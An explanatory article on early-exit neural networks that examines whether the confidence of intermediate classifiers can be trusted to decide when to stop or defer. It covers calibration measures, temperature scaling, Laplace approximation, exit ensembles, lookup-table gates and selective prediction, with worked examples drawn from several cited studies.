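# Can the confidence of intermediate neural network classifiers be trusted to decide when to stop or defer?

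## How a network decides to stop early, and what calibration means

An early-exit neural network can give its answer before it has run all of its layers. An ordinary image classifier runs every picture through the same layers and gives an answer only at the last one, so an easy picture takes as much computation as a hard one. In an early-exit network, some of the earlier layers have a small classifier attached. Each of these intermediate classifiers produces an answer and a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1. A rule called the gate compares the confidence with a threshold. If the confidence is high enough, the network stops and returns that answer. Otherwise it continues to the next point where it can answer, called an exit.

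An intermediate classifier works from a partly processed input and usually makes more mistakes than the final one. The right answer is unknown at the time of the decision, so the gate can use only the classifier's own confidence. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that confidence, and much of the disagreement concerns a property called calibration.

### One image, four exits

*Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (Meronen, Trapp and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network with four exits that classifies images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in 100 classes. Reaching the first exit takes 6.86 million floating-point operations (FLOPs, single arithmetic steps). Counted from the input, the second exit takes 14.35 million, the third 26.13 million and the fourth 38.04 million.

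Suppose a photograph of a tiger in snow enters this network. The first block of layers turns the pixels into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The classifier at the first exit condenses the hidden state into a shorter list, $\phi_1$, and a linear layer then multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned constant for each class. At exit $k$ the result is

$$z_k = W_k\,\phi_k + b_k ,$$

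which holds one raw score, or logit, per class. Raw scores can be any numbers at all, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)} .$$

For three classes with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the most probable class, and its confidence is that class's probability, 0.67.

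Now let the threshold be 0.9, and let the confidences be as follows (they are invented, whereas the costs are real). The first exit gives "leopard" with confidence 0.38, which is too low, so the second block of layers runs. The second exit gives "tiger" with 0.71, still too low. The third gives "tiger" with 0.93 and the network stops, having spent 26.13 million operations and saved 31% of the full cost. Had no exit reached 0.9, the fourth would have answered anyway, whatever its confidence. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, write the rule compactly. If $c_l$ is the confidence at exit $l$, $\lambda$ the threshold and $L$ the last exit, the network answers at

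$$e = \min\{\, l < L : c_l \ge \lambda \,\}, \quad \text{or at } L \text{ if no exit qualifies.}$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the same tiger picture leaves at the second exit, still with the right answer, and the saving rises to 62%. At 0.35 it leaves at the first exit, which saves 82% but gives the wrong answer, "leopard". A lower threshold makes the network faster and, on average, less accurate, though each additional layer is not guaranteed to improve the answer for every picture.

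### Accuracy against computation

Two designs from the 2010s set the pattern for most later work. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added side branches to three well-known image networks and trained all the exits together, by minimising a weighted sum of their errors. Their gate used entropy in place of the top probability. Entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share, so a picture leaves when its entropy falls *below* the threshold. Each exit had its own threshold. The results on an ordinary processor (CPU) were these:

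| Network and task | Accuracy without early exits | Accuracy with early exits | Share of pictures leaving at each exit | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.20% | 99.25% | 94.3%, 5.6% | 5.4× |
| AlexNet, photographs in 10 classes | 78.38% | 79.19% | 65.6%, 25.2%, 9.2% | 1.5× |
| ResNet, photographs in 10 classes | 80.70% | 79.17% | 41.5%, 13.8%, 44.7% | 1.9× |

Handwritten digits are easy, and nearly all of them exit at the first classifier with no loss of accuracy. On the photographs, AlexNet gains a little accuracy, which Teerapittayanon and colleagues attribute to the joint training, while ResNet loses one and a half percentage points and still sends almost half of its inputs to the last layer.

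Adding exits to an existing network can also make it less accurate. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that adding a single intermediate classifier to a ResNet lowered the accuracy of the *final* classifier by up to 7%. They suspect that training the early classifier makes the early features more useful for immediate classification but loses information that later layers need. Early classification is also difficult because the early layers of an image network represent fine detail such as edges, while identifying an object requires coarse features that normally appear only near the end. Their architecture, MSDNet, computes fine and coarse features side by side from the first layer, and connects each layer to all later ones so that they can recover lost information. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in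 1,000 classes, it reached about 75% accuracy with an average of 1.7 billion operations per picture, about six percentage points more than a ResNet with the same computation. The four-exit network in the tiger example is a small MSDNet.

MSDNet's gate uses the top softmax probability, and Huang and colleagues derive its thresholds from a computational budget. They assume that a fixed fraction $q$ of the pictures that reach any exit will leave there. The share leaving at exit $k$ is then proportional to $(1-q)^{k-1}q$, and they can calculate the average number of operations per picture from these shares and the operations needed to reach each exit. With $q = 0.5$ in the four-exit network, 53% of pictures leave at the first exit, 27% at the second, 13% at the third and 7% at the last. The average is 13.5 million operations, a little over a third of what the full network uses. If that is within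 the budget, they use held-out pictures to find the thresholds that produce these shares.

The accuracy lost through such a saving varies a great deal. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of an MSDNet on CIFAR-100 as 71.4% at a quarter of the full computation, 75.0% at half and 75.5% at three quarters. For a small vision transformer (a newer type of image network) on ImageNet, the figures were 39.7%, 71.0% and 80.2%. Cutting computation from three quarters to half therefore lowers accuracy by half a point for the MSDNet and about nine points for the transformer. Some of this difference presumably reflects the architecture, since MSDNet was built for early exits, but the tasks differ as well.

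A threshold chosen to meet a budget does not guarantee any particular accuracy. It could be 0.62 or 0.97, because the method uses confidence only to rank the pictures. Other designers treat the confidence as a probability of being correct when they choose the threshold. Pacheco, Couto and Simeone (2020), in *Calibration-Aided Edge Inference Offloading via Adaptive Model Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks*, set it equal to the accuracy they want from the early exit, so a target of 85% becomes a threshold of 0.85. This requires much more than a sensible ranking, because the confidence has to be correct as a probability.

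### Stopping and deferring

So far, an input with low confidence has continued through more layers of the same network. A gate can also defer, which means sending the input to a different model or to a person. Stopping early saves computation on inputs for which running the rest of the network would be a waste. The purpose of deferring is to prevent errors, so the gate has to pick out inputs that the current model would probably answer wrongly.

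The two aims can call for opposite actions on the same input. Suppose no exit of the network can classify a blurred photograph correctly. If the only alternative is to run more layers, the network should stop at the first exit, because the remaining layers would use computation and still get it wrong. If a radiologist or a much larger model is available, the network should pass the photograph on. Low confidence at the first exit is therefore a good reason to defer this input, but not to run more layers on it.

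Early exits and deferral are both commonly used on phones and other small devices. In the system of Pacheco and colleagues, the mobile device runs the first layers and an early exit, and the cloud runs the remaining layers if the confidence is below the target. This is continuing rather than deferring, because the same network finishes the job, although sending data to the cloud makes continuing slow. *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference* (2025) studies deferral, where the device runs a light model and sends uncertain inputs to a separate, more accurate model on a server. *Ask the Expert* (2026) places the second model on a nearby machine and trains it as a specialist. There too, the operator sets the threshold, and lowering it means that fewer images leave the device, which reduces delay and energy use.

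A cascade is a sequence of separate models in which each one runs only if the model before it defers. The idea is older than deep learning. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) gives the classical example of the Viola-Jones face detector, which used a series of increasingly complex classifiers to quickly discard regions without a face. Current cascades often consist of language models. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a small model grades student work and states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and a larger model regrades the work when that confidence falls below a threshold. The study ran both models on all 2,100 grading decisions, tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99, and chose the one that sent the fewest decisions to the larger model while keeping agreement close to the larger model's own level. Like MSDNet's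 budget, this procedure uses only the order of the confidences.

Many systems defer to a person as a last resort. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that should pass control to doctors when its confidence is low.

Where should the threshold for deferring lie? *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) derives an answer from expected costs. If the small model's confidence $p$ is its true chance of being right, accepting its answer carries an expected error of $1-p$. Deferring carries the large model's error rate plus a price for the extra computation. The small model should therefore answer whenever

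$$p \ge 1 - (\text{error rate of the large model} + \text{price of calling it}) .$$

Suppose the large model errs on 8% of inputs and the operator counts each call to it as equivalent to another 4 points of error. Deferring then carries a total penalty of 0.12, so the threshold is 0.88. If the small model's confidence is 0.9 on inputs where it is right only 80% of the time, the gate accepts its answers at an expected error of 0.20, which is worse than the penalty for deferring. The derivation also assumes that the large model has the same error rate on all inputs, but it may do worse than its average on the inputs the small model passes on, because these are mostly hard.

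In practice, according to *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025), operators typically simply set the threshold equal to the reliability they want, so someone who tolerates 10% failures uses 0.9. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that thresholding the top confidence this way comes with no formal guarantee.

### Calibration and how to measure it

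A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 answers that it gives with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's answer, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The definition concerns groups of predictions. A single answer with confidence 0.8 is simply right or wrong, and no amount of calibration settles which.

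A network is overconfident when its predictions are correct less often than its confidence implies. Guo and colleagues found that many networks of 2017 were overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that some newer image architectures were among the best calibrated. Overconfidence makes a gate stop inputs too early, or keep them with a small model that should have passed them on.

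A reliability diagram shows how well a classifier is calibrated. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points lie along the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may affect a handful of predictions or most of them.

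The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, and it does take the size of the bins into account. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr| ,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, acc the share of them that are right and conf their average confidence. A small made-up case with 100 predictions in three bins shows the arithmetic:

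| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Low | 20 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09, which means that confidence and accuracy are nine percentage points apart on average. The classifier is overconfident in the high and middle bins and slightly underconfident in the low bin. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, the underconfident bin adds to the total instead of cancelling part of it. If a gate with a threshold of 0.9 accepts exactly the predictions in the high bin, the operator expects about 95% of the accepted answers to be right, but only 88% are. The error rate among accepted answers is therefore 12%, more than twice the roughly 5% that the confidence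 implies.

The usual remedy is temperature scaling. It divides all the raw scores by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_c \; \mathrm{softmax}(z / T)_c .$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. To find $T$, one picks the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood on held-out examples with known answers. This loss is large when the true class gets little probability. In the three-class example with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 turns the scores into 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot change a single classifier's answers or its accuracy.

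Temperature scaling can change the accuracy of an early-exit network. With a threshold of 0.6, the input in the example above would stop without scaling but continue with scaling, and a later exit may give a different answer. Each exit can also have its own temperature, as in the experiments of Meronen and colleagues, so scaling can change which exit an input stops at, an effect with no equivalent in a single classifier.

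Unlike ECE, which depends on the level of the confidence, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In failure prediction, the task of telling right answers from wrong ones, the right answers are the positive cases. Suppose three right answers have confidences 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong ones have 0.70 and 0.50. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in all but one (0.60 against 0.70), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

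Halving all five confidences would ruin any calibration they had but leave the AUROC at 0.83. Conversely, a classifier that reports 0.72 for every input and is right 72% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless to a gate.

### Three views of what the gate needs

Pacheco and colleagues argue that intermediate classifiers need to be calibrated before deployment, so that answers accepted at a threshold of 0.85 are correct about 85% of the time or more. Kubaty and colleagues consider calibration the wrong target and train a small additional model to predict whether stopping is the right decision. Stopping is right if the current answer is correct or if every later exit would also be wrong. Jazbec and colleagues leave the confidence unchanged and choose the threshold on held-out data, with a statistical guarantee that the average loss from stopping early stays below a limit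 the user sets.

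## The view that intermediate classifiers must be calibrated first

Researchers who hold this view accept using confidence to decide when to stop or defer, but think intermediate classifiers must be calibrated first. When their confidence is too high, the network stops early on wrong answers, and the later layers that could have corrected them never run. These researchers propose calibrating every intermediate classifier before deployment and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

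### How deep classifiers became overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were often poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet. Most of the networks they tested, including some that classify text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

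Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss, the negative log-likelihood. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by moving the probability of each correct class closer to 1. A large network has the capacity to do this, and its confidence on new images then rises more than its accuracy. In one training run, the loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the probabilities got worse even as the network classified more images correctly. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a rescaling of the values between layers) and a weaker penalty on large weights were all associated with a higher ECE, but Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these is the cause.

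Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. The ResNet's ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 161-layer network on ImageNet fell from 6.28% to 1.99%. More flexible corrections often did no better. Matrix scaling, which transforms the raw scores with a matrix of fitted numbers, overfitted the held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so its success suggests that most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence. This is encouraging for early-exit networks, which would need only one fitted number per exit.

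Later work weakened the idea that accurate networks tend to be overconfident. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers and the MLP-Mixer, which don't use the sliding filters (convolutions) of older image networks, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. They were still better calibrated than the others after temperature scaling corrected each model's average over- or underconfidence. Within most families, larger models had higher calibration error, as Guo and colleagues had found, but made fewer mistakes. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. One ResNet-based model had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture plays a large part. However, they studied only final outputs, and good calibration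 there does not imply that a small classifier attached halfway through the same network is also well calibrated.

### A device that keeps too many images

Pacheco and colleagues tested the argument directly on an early-exit network. They split an AlexNet between a mobile device and the cloud, with the device running only the first convolutional layer and one intermediate classifier. They trained the network on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), fitted a temperature for the intermediate classifier on 3,000 others, and tested on 7,000. As before, the threshold equals the accuracy the operator wants from the device.

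Without calibration, the device kept more images than it should have, and its accuracy on them fell short of the target. After calibration, it sent more images to the cloud, and its accuracy on the images it kept was near or above the target. Total accuracy, including images classified in the cloud, also rose.

Because an average can hide periods of low accuracy, Pacheco and colleagues divided the test images into batches of 512 and counted the batches in which the device's accuracy fell below the target. With a target of about 0.875, close to 40% of batches fell below it without calibration and practically none did with calibration. The 7,000 test images fill only 13 batches, so 40% is about five batches.

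They then added a time limit, so that a batch fails if it takes too long or if its total accuracy is below the target. The times combine published measurements of AlexNet's layers on an ordinary processor, measurements on a cloud machine, and an assumed wireless link of 18.8 megabits per second. With a target of 85%, the uncalibrated network failed on about 70% of batches even with a generous time limit, whereas the calibrated one failed on as few as 10%. With a target of 75%, the uncalibrated network could do better, because both versions exceeded the target and the calibrated one lost time sending images to the cloud that it could have classified locally.

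Adding a second intermediate classifier on the device made the uncalibrated network fail more often under generous time limits, but not the calibrated one. This is perhaps the study's best evidence for calibrating early-exit networks in particular. Each additional exit is another point where an overconfident network can stop too soon, a problem ordinary classifiers don't have.

Pacheco and colleagues compare the two versions at the same threshold, which weakens the comparison because the calibrated network uses the cloud more at that threshold. With a single exit, dividing the scores by a temperature is nearly the same as raising the threshold. In a two-class task with a temperature of 2, a calibrated confidence of 0.85 corresponds exactly to an uncalibrated confidence of 0.97, so a gate set at 0.97 on the original confidence would make identical decisions. With ten classes the correspondence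 is only approximate, but an operator could probably have obtained most of the improvement by choosing a higher threshold. Calibration is still a valuable convenience, because after one fit the operator can set a target of 80%, 85% or 90% without searching for a new threshold each time.

Even after calibration, the threshold is a cautious setting, because it is the lowest confidence that the gate accepts and most accepted images have a higher one. A calibrated gate at 0.85 will therefore usually be more than 85% accurate on the images it keeps, and will send more images to the cloud than an 85% accuracy target requires.

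### Calibrating every exit

Temperature scaling adjusts all predictions at an exit by the same rule. Meronen and colleagues wanted a correction that also depends on the image. They distinguish uncertainty that arises because an image is ambiguous, for instance because it contains objects of two classes, from uncertainty that arises because the training data do not determine which weights are right. An ordinary network has only one set of weights, so its softmax probabilities leave out the second kind.

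Their method keeps the trained network and treats only the last linear layer of each exit as uncertain. The Laplace approximation centers a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, on that layer's trained weights, which are the most probable ones. Its width in each direction depends on how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move that way. The Gaussian is wide where the loss hardly changes, because many other weights would have fitted the training data almost as well.

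For a given image, uncertainty about the weights becomes uncertainty about the raw scores. Let $\hat\phi$ be the image's list of features $\phi$ with a 1 added at the end, so that one matrix $\hat W$ can hold both the weights and the constants. The scores then follow the distribution

$$\hat z \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\hat W^{\top}\hat\phi,\; (\hat\phi^{\top} V \hat\phi)\, U\right),$$

where $V$ and $U$ are matrices that describe the curvature of the loss. The mean is simply the network's original scores. The factor $\hat\phi^{\top} V \hat\phi$ is a single number, and it is large when the image has features that the training data constrained poorly. The method draws $S$ random sets of scores from this distribution, divides each by the exit's temperature $T$, applies softmax and averages the results:

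$$p = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat z^{(s)}/T\right).$$

A two-class example with $T=1$ shows why averaging lowers the confidence. If the top score leads by 2, softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.88. Now suppose the lead is uncertain, and two draws give 0 and 4. The average lead is still 2, but the two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average to 0.74. A wider spread around the same average lead would lower the confidence further.

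Besides its temperature, each exit has its own prior variance, which controls how far the weights may plausibly lie from zero. Meronen and colleagues try 100 pairs of values and keep the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images. They also had to limit the method's computation, or it would cancel the savings from stopping early. With 1,000 classes and 50 draws, the obvious implementation takes at least 435 million operations per exit, while reaching the first exit of their small ImageNet network takes 340 million. They therefore do most of the calculation before deployment, and the remaining computation for sampling grows in proportion to the number of classes instead of its cube.

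The last step is to average over exits. By the time an image reaches exit $k$, the network has already computed the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, so it can combine them at almost no cost:

$$p_k^{\mathrm{ens}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\, p_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m},$$

where $w_m$ is the number of operations needed to reach exit $m$. Later exits count for more because they rest on more computation. In the small CIFAR-100 network, the three exits that contribute at exit 3 have weights of 14%, 30% and 55%. Take the tiger in snow again, and suppose that the first exit, which answered "leopard", gave "tiger" a probability of 0.30. The second gave it 0.71 and the third 0.93. The weighted average is 0.77, so with a threshold of 0.9 the network no longer stops at the third exit. The disagreement at the first exit has lowered the confidence two exits later.

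### Better decisions or better predictions

On CIFAR-100, the complete method reduced the small MSDNet's ECE from 0.182 to 0.017 and raised its accuracy from 69.25% to 69.84%. Meronen and colleagues also tested the method's components separately. All versions start from the same trained network, so differences between training runs do not affect the comparison. Each figure is an average over a range of computational budgets.

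| Version | CIFAR-100, small network: accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100, large network: accuracy | ECE | ImageNet, small network: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MSDNet | 69.25% | 0.182 | 75.36% | 0.178 | 68.15% | 0.019 |
| Temperature only | 69.06% | 0.079 | 75.27% | 0.059 | 68.15% | 0.019 |
| Laplace and temperature | 69.06% | 0.073 | 75.32% | 0.075 | 68.10% | 0.015 |
| Averaging over exits only | 69.97% | 0.080 | 76.32% | 0.061 | 68.27% | 0.055 |
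| Averaging and temperature | 69.99% | 0.028 | 76.22% | 0.032 | 68.25% | 0.038 |
| Averaging, Laplace and temperature | 69.84% | 0.017 | 76.34% | 0.025 | 68.31% | 0.052 |

These figures do not support the simple version of the argument. On CIFAR-100, a temperature alone more than halves the ECE, but accuracy falls slightly. Adding the Laplace approximation barely changes either result. Accuracy rises only in the versions that average over exits, and on ImageNet averaging also makes calibration worse. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, the plain small network had an ECE of 0.18 and an accuracy of 61.0%. With a temperature alone, the ECE was 0.01 and the accuracy 60.8%. With averaging alone, they were 0.08 and 61.9%.

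Much of this is probably due to how Meronen and colleagues choose thresholds. They derive them from a computational budget, as MSDNet does, so only the order of the confidences matters and temperature scaling helps little. The method of Pacheco and colleagues also depends on the confidence values themselves, and there temperature scaling makes a large difference. Kubaty and colleagues report that overconfident exits can outperform calibrated ones.

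Meronen and colleagues interpret their results more favourably. They note that the plain ImageNet networks were already well calibrated, presumably because they were too small to overfit such a large dataset, so there was little left to gain. The results across network sizes fit this explanation. From the small to the large ImageNet network, the plain ECE rises from 0.019 to 0.050, and the full method's accuracy gain rises from 0.16 to 0.47 percentage points. But averaging alone gains almost the same, 0.12 points for the small network and 0.49 for the large one.

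Averaging could help by producing better answers at each exit or by improving the choice of when to stop. To separate the two effects, Meronen and colleagues let the full method decide where each CIFAR-100 image should exit, then scored the plain network's answer at that exit. Accuracy was higher than when the plain network decided when to stop, so the decisions had improved. Accuracy rose further when they also used the full method's answers, so the predictions had improved too.

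They themselves call this experiment "problematic" because one model decides when to stop based on another model's predictions. If the two models get different images right, a good decision for one may look bad for the other. The full method's confidence at an exit also depends on the predictions of all earlier exits, as in the tiger example, so its decisions may be better because of this additional information rather than because its confidence matches its accuracy. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, though the results in the table fit the first better.

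### Replacing confidence with measured accuracy

A confidence of 0.95 may not mean 95% accuracy, but the accuracy it corresponds to can be measured. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, do this with a lookup table for each exit. They run held-out images through the network, sort them into 50 bins by confidence and record the share of right answers in each bin. When a new image reaches the exit, the gate looks up the accuracy of its bin and stops if it is at least a target $\delta$. Suppose held-out predictions with confidence around 0.95 were right only 88% of the time. With a target of 0.90, an ordinary gate would accept a new prediction with confidence 0.95, whereas this gate would continue.

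The method, called Performance Control Early Exiting, amounts to histogram binning at every exit. Histogram binning is one of the corrections that Guo and colleagues tested on ordinary classifiers. Some bins contain very few images, so a second version first replaces each held-out image's result (right or wrong) with the average result of the 150 images closest to it in confidence.

Calibration lets an operator use one target for all exits. Without calibration, a confidence of 0.8 may correspond to different accuracies at the second exit and the seventh, so the operator ought to tune each threshold separately. With eight exits and ten candidate values for each threshold, there are 100 million combinations.

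On CIFAR-100, a large MSDNet with a target accuracy of 73% reached 73.97% with the smoothed version, but only 72.72% when the gate compared the raw confidence with 0.73. Temperature scaling followed by an ordinary threshold did better than raw confidence and slightly worse than the lookup tables. This is expected under the calibration view, because thresholding and the lookup tables would be equivalent if calibration were perfect.

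The higher accuracy also took more computation: 3.02 exits on average against 2.43. A fair comparison would hold the computation fixed. The CIFAR-10 results of Mofakhami and colleagues allow this, because some settings of the two gates happen to cost nearly the same:

| MSDNet | Gate | Threshold | Accuracy | Operations per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Lookup table | 0.75 | 92.32% | 10.13 |
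| Small | Raw confidence | 0.92 | 92.61% | 9.74 |
| Large | Lookup table | 0.75 | 92.31% | 11.88 |
| Large | Raw confidence | 0.85 | 92.55% | 11.72 |
| Large | Lookup table | 0.85 | 93.11% | 17.00 |
| Large | Raw confidence | 0.93 | 93.20% | 16.36 |

For the same amount of computation, the raw confidence is slightly more accurate in all three pairs. The differences are small, but they are not evidence that the lookup table picks better images to stop on. The lookup table's benefit is control over the accuracy, but that control is loose. With a target of 75%, the networks in the table are right 92% of the time. Accuracy can also fall below the target, because the last exit has to answer every image that reaches it, however low the accuracy of its bin, and because the lookup table comes from a finite sample without the kind of statistical guarantee that Jazbec and colleagues provide.

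In the same study, the intermediate classifiers were miscalibrated, but less so than the final one, which complicates the claim that the intermediate classifiers are the overconfident ones. In the large MSDNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE rose from 0.062 at the first exit to 0.139 at the eighth, with one small dip. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.051 at the first layer to 0.299 at the last.

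A transformer pretrained on a very large collection behaved differently again. Mofakhami and colleagues introduce the problem with an example from this network. With a threshold of 0.75, it misclassifies a simple picture of a snake and stops at the fifth of its twelve layers. But across ImageNet as a whole, they found the network underconfident at most exits and overconfident only after the ninth, so the snake error is not typical. Thresholding this network's raw confidence gave higher accuracy but used more computation, and both gates had about the same trade-off between the two. An operator who assumes overconfidence and raises the threshold would only make such a network slower.

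Mofakhami and colleagues also report poor results for the Laplace approximation, but their test should not count against the method. They drew only one random set of scores per image and left the temperature and prior variance at their default values. With this setup, the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.09% to 87.40% as the threshold *rose* from 0.75 to 0.92, probably because a single draw can produce high confidence by chance and a strict threshold selects those draws. Averaging over many draws is meant to prevent this.

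### Requiring agreement

In Meronen and colleagues' experiments, averaging over exits improved accuracy because it brought in other classifiers' answers. *SQUAD* (Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by running three separate early-exit networks side by side. At each exit depth the networks vote in turn, starting with the one that needs the least computation. If two of them choose the same class, the system tests whether their confidence is high enough to stop. If no two agree, all three continue to the next exit.

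The test uses a lower bound in place of the average confidence. With $n$ agreeing networks whose confidences have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the system stops if

$$\mu - t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} > \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution for a one-sided 95% bound. Voting ends as soon as two networks agree, so $n$ is 2 and $t$ is 6.31. Confidences of 0.97 and 0.95 have a mean of 0.96, but the bound is about 0.90, and a threshold of 0.95 rejects them. Two confidences of 0.96 would pass. In effect the test penalises any difference between the two numbers heavily. It offers no protection when both networks are equally overconfident about the same wrong class.

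The method therefore depends on networks that make different mistakes. Gambella and colleagues use an automated search to find three networks that are each accurate but often disagree at every exit. On CIFAR-100, pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 21% of images at the first exit.

Compared with a single early-exit network from an earlier search method, the three networks together raised accuracy from 79.25% to 82.20% on CIFAR-100, and from 51.10% to 57.05% on a reduced version of ImageNet. The waiting time, estimated from operation counts on the assumption that the three networks run in parallel, was about the same. The total computation was 2.8 times as large, which is a serious drawback for a battery-powered device. The networks also came from different design families, so the voting rule may not account for all of the accuracy gain.

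Calibration improved less than accuracy on the harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the overall ECE was 8.30%, against 9.15% for the single network. It was 0.76% at the first exit, 6.53% at the second and 21.50% at the last. Gambella and colleagues attribute the high error at the last exit to the hard images that remain there, on which the networks are overconfident. Calibration error at the last exit does no harm when the gate only decides when to stop, because no decision remains, but it would matter a great deal if the system could still defer to a person.

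### Confident mistakes that should go to an expert

A temperature or a vote of similar networks can do little about an input that looks easy but is hard. *Know What You Don't Know* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) gives examples from film reviews that BERT, a language model, has to label as positive or negative. The phrase "a movie with two stars" counts as positive in the data because the stars are actors, but the model's exits classify it as negative with an average confidence of 0.83. Bajpai and Hanawal call this fake confidence and observe that deeper layers rarely correct it. Running more layers on such an input is therefore usually a waste.

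Bajpai and Hanawal therefore add selective prediction, which lets the model decline to answer and defer to an expert. Existing methods usually decline when confidence is low, so they miss confident mistakes. Bajpai and Hanawal attach a second small classifier to each layer that estimates from the hidden state whether the input is hard. To get hard examples for training it, they average the probability that all exits assign to the *true* class of each training text, and label the third of texts with the lowest averages as hard. Texts on which the model is confidently wrong have very low averages, so this group includes them as well as texts on which the model is uncertain.

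At every layer except the last, the system first checks the hardness score and sends the text to the expert if the score is at or above a threshold. Otherwise, the model answers if the exit's confidence is at or above a second threshold, and runs the next layer if it is not. At the last layer, the system uses only the confidence to decide whether to answer or defer.

Averaged over eight language tasks, BERT without early exits made errors on 10.6% of inputs. With the new method, the error rate was 4.9% on the 86.0% of inputs that the system answered itself, at 2.05 times the speed. Most of this reduction comes from letting the system decline inputs. BERT with an ordinary confidence threshold at its last layer had an error rate of 6.3% while answering 84.2% of inputs. An early-exit version with such a threshold had an error rate of 6.8% while answering 85.7%, at 1.71 times the speed. The drop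 from 6.8% to 4.9% is the fairest measure of the hardness classifiers, and it is still substantial. The speed-up is more doubtful, because it counts an input sent to the expert at layer 3 as saving nine layers and leaves out the time the expert takes. Bajpai and Hanawal also assume that the expert always gives the true label.

They derive how good the hardness classifier has to be. If an exit errs on a share $q$ of inputs and the hardness classifier on a share $q^d$, the error rate among accepted answers stays below $\gamma$ when

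$$q^d < \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{\gamma}-1\right)\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

For $q = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.31, which is lenient. Suppose the classifier errs on 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 inputs, the exit gets 80 right, and 56 of these pass. It gets 20 wrong, and 6 of these pass. The error rate among the accepted answers is then 6 out of 62, just under 10%. But the system sends the other 38 inputs to the expert, which the formula doesn't account for. The calculation also equates "hard" with "wrong", although the training labels define hardness by an average over all exits.

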